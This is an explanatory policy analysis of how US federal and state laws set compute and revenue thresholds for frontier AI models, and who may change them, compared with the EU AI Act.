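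## Compute thresholds in United States law and who may change them

Parliament and the Council control Seveso III's quantities, and the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act. Lawmakers and officials in the United States have tried other arrangements, mostly with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is ten times the AI Act's.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, less than six weeks before the EU's negotiators reached their deal. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including plans to train them, the results of safety tests and the measures protecting their weights (the parameters that training produces). Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting duties applied to:

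- models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- computing clusters in a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days and reach the biological threshold in 17 minutes. The order also counted integer (whole-number) operations, whereas the AI Act's threshold is stated only in floating-point operations.

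The order required Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly, as needed, after consulting three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence. That wording would have let Commerce replace compute with a different measure. The order gave Congress no chance to object, so Commerce formally had more freedom than the Commission has under the AI Act.

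The main threshold was high for its time, at about twice the compute of Gemini Ultra. Among models with a known compute estimate, Grok-3 was the first above the threshold, on Epoch AI's figures, and it came out in February 2025. President Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The duty to report planned training could have applied to Grok-3 before then.

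The revocation removed the reporting duties along with the compute threshold. Under the AI Act, Parliament or the Council could take away the Commission's power to amend the threshold, but providers' duties would continue because the Act itself imposes them.

### The export rule's self-adjusting threshold

A week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the AI Diffusion framework rule. Most of it concerned chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* says the rule didn't control open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

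A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad unless an exception applied, such as the one for companies from certain listed countries. According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, the control could also cover weights produced abroad in data centres using advanced chips subject to US export rules.

AGORA's summary calls the compute threshold "adjustable". Analysts generally understood the adjustment to work like this: the threshold started at 10^26 operations, and a closed model was controlled only if its training had also taken more compute than that of the largest open-weight model. In other words,

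threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the training compute of the largest open-weight model

Suppose three companies have closed models trained with 1.5 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations.

| Largest open-weight model | Threshold | Closed models controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10^25 (about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model) | 10^26 | all three |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | the two larger ones |
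| 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | only the largest |

The reasoning behind such a formula is that an export licence achieves little if foreign buyers can download a comparable model for free. But the formula compares compute, and models trained with the same compute may not be equally capable. An open model trained inefficiently with 5 × 10^26 operations would lift the control on a much better closed model trained with 3 × 10^26.

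Any developer could have raised the threshold, including one in a country the rule was meant to keep advanced models from. A company could have done so deliberately, by publishing an old model that took a lot of compute to train in order to exempt a newer, more efficient one. The company would have given up more than by gaming the European proposals tied to the largest known training run, because it would have had to give a model away. Nobody could have lowered the threshold again without amending the rule, because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

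None of this happened. *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but that companies didn't have to comply until 15 May. In May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also promised a replacement. AGORA now lists the rule as defunct, so there is no evidence of how a self-adjusting threshold works in practice.

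### Secret benchmarks in the 2026 order

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It has a category of "covered frontier models", and whether a model belongs to it depends on classified benchmarks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that several agencies had 60 days to set up the evaluation process, after which the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified.

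Benchmarks could identify a capable model trained with little compute. But if the benchmarks are secret, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't tell when officials have made the test stricter or easier. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the government doesn't plan to publish the resulting review framework either, and the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

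The secrecy matters less than it would under the AI Act because the framework is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service says the order does not require licensing or clearance before release.

### Three states with the same two thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws for developers of the largest models. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the Illinois law, SB 315, follows the other two in its main definitions. All three define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company with such a model whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

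Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new frontier models and report serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and provide the state with summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The table draws on the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

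| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Agency that reports on the law | Department of Technology | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
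| First report due | by 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 | by 1 January 2029 |
| Must the report address the definitions? | yes | no, it includes recommended updates "if any" | no, it includes recommended updates "if any" |
| Can the agency change either threshold? | no | no | no |

California's department has the most specific task. Every year it must recommend whether and how to change three definitions, so that "frontier model", for example, still refers to models at the frontier. As of early December 2026, its first deadline was a few weeks away. The department can recommend no changes, and the legislature can ignore its recommendations. The AI Act, by contrast, gives the Commission the power to change the threshold but sets no timetable for reviewing it.

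The department must also consider whether developers could tell before training if a new definition would cover them, how simple the definition would be to apply, and whether outsiders could check the result. The present compute threshold is predictable and simple to apply, but hard for outsiders to check because companies keep their figures secret. A threshold tied to the largest known training run would also be hard to check, and developers would find it hard to predict whether it covered them. Secret benchmarks like the NSA's would fail on all three criteria.

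A separate Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have created a similar review by directing the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions. The law that passed does not require the reporting agency to discuss the definitions.

New York's office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act. It presumably can't replace 10^26 with another number, because that would contradict the statute, but it might be able to clarify what counts as training compute. All three laws count the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but they don't mention synthetic data. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to generate data for it, an office rule on synthetic data could determine whether the law covers the model.

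### How fast legislatures can act

New York has already changed its criteria for covered developers once, before the law applied to anyone. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 defined them by their spending on compute (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that this narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties.

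The amendment took 78 days from its introduction on 8 January 2026 to the governor's signature on 27 March, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). A delegated act under the AI Act could take longer if Parliament or the Council used the full six months for objections. But the governor and legislative leaders had agreed on the change before the bill existed. Without such an agreement, a state legislature might take years to act on its agency's advice, or might never act on it.

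The state thresholds should be harder to abolish than the federal ones, because a governor can't repeal a statute alone, whereas a new president could revoke the 2023 order without Congress. The federal reporting duties were fragile because they came from a presidential order, and Commerce's power to update the thresholds had little to do with it. A legislature could write the duties into a statute and let an agency adjust only the threshold, as the EU did in the AI Act. None of the three states did this, although all of them let agencies decide which federal incident-reporting rules companies may follow instead of the state's.

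The compute threshold is also harder to change because three laws use the same number. If California alone lowered its threshold, developers would face different rules in different states, and New York amended its law partly to avoid such differences.

### What the revenue threshold does

A second criterion, such as revenue, limits how many developers face the heavier duties as training runs grow. If four developers each train a model four times as large as their last while their revenues stay the same, a revenue threshold still excludes any developer that was below it before, even if its new model exceeds the compute threshold.

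| Developer's annual revenue | Earlier model | Later model | Status before | Status after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | large frontier developer | large frontier developer |
| $2 billion | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | not covered | large frontier developer |
| $80 million | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | not covered | frontier developer |
| $5 million | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | not covered | frontier developer |

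If compute were the only criterion, the number of developers with the heavier duties would rise from one to four, but with the revenue threshold it rises only to two. The two small companies still have to publish information about their models and report incidents, but in New York and Illinois the penalties for breaching the main duties apply only to large frontier developers.

A developer must exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue threshold does not extend the laws to capable models trained with less compute. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The state laws require a published report for each new model above that figure, so most of those models would be exempt from the reporting requirement regardless of the company's revenue.

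It makes lowering the compute threshold less burdensome for small companies, which is presumably why Anthropic recommended 10^25 for large developers. Legislators would need to draft such a change carefully, because under the present laws a large frontier developer must also be a frontier developer. Simply replacing 10^26 with 10^25 would therefore extend the lighter duties to many small companies.

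Revenue is easier to check than compute, since companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties. If its revenue first passed $500 million in March 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.
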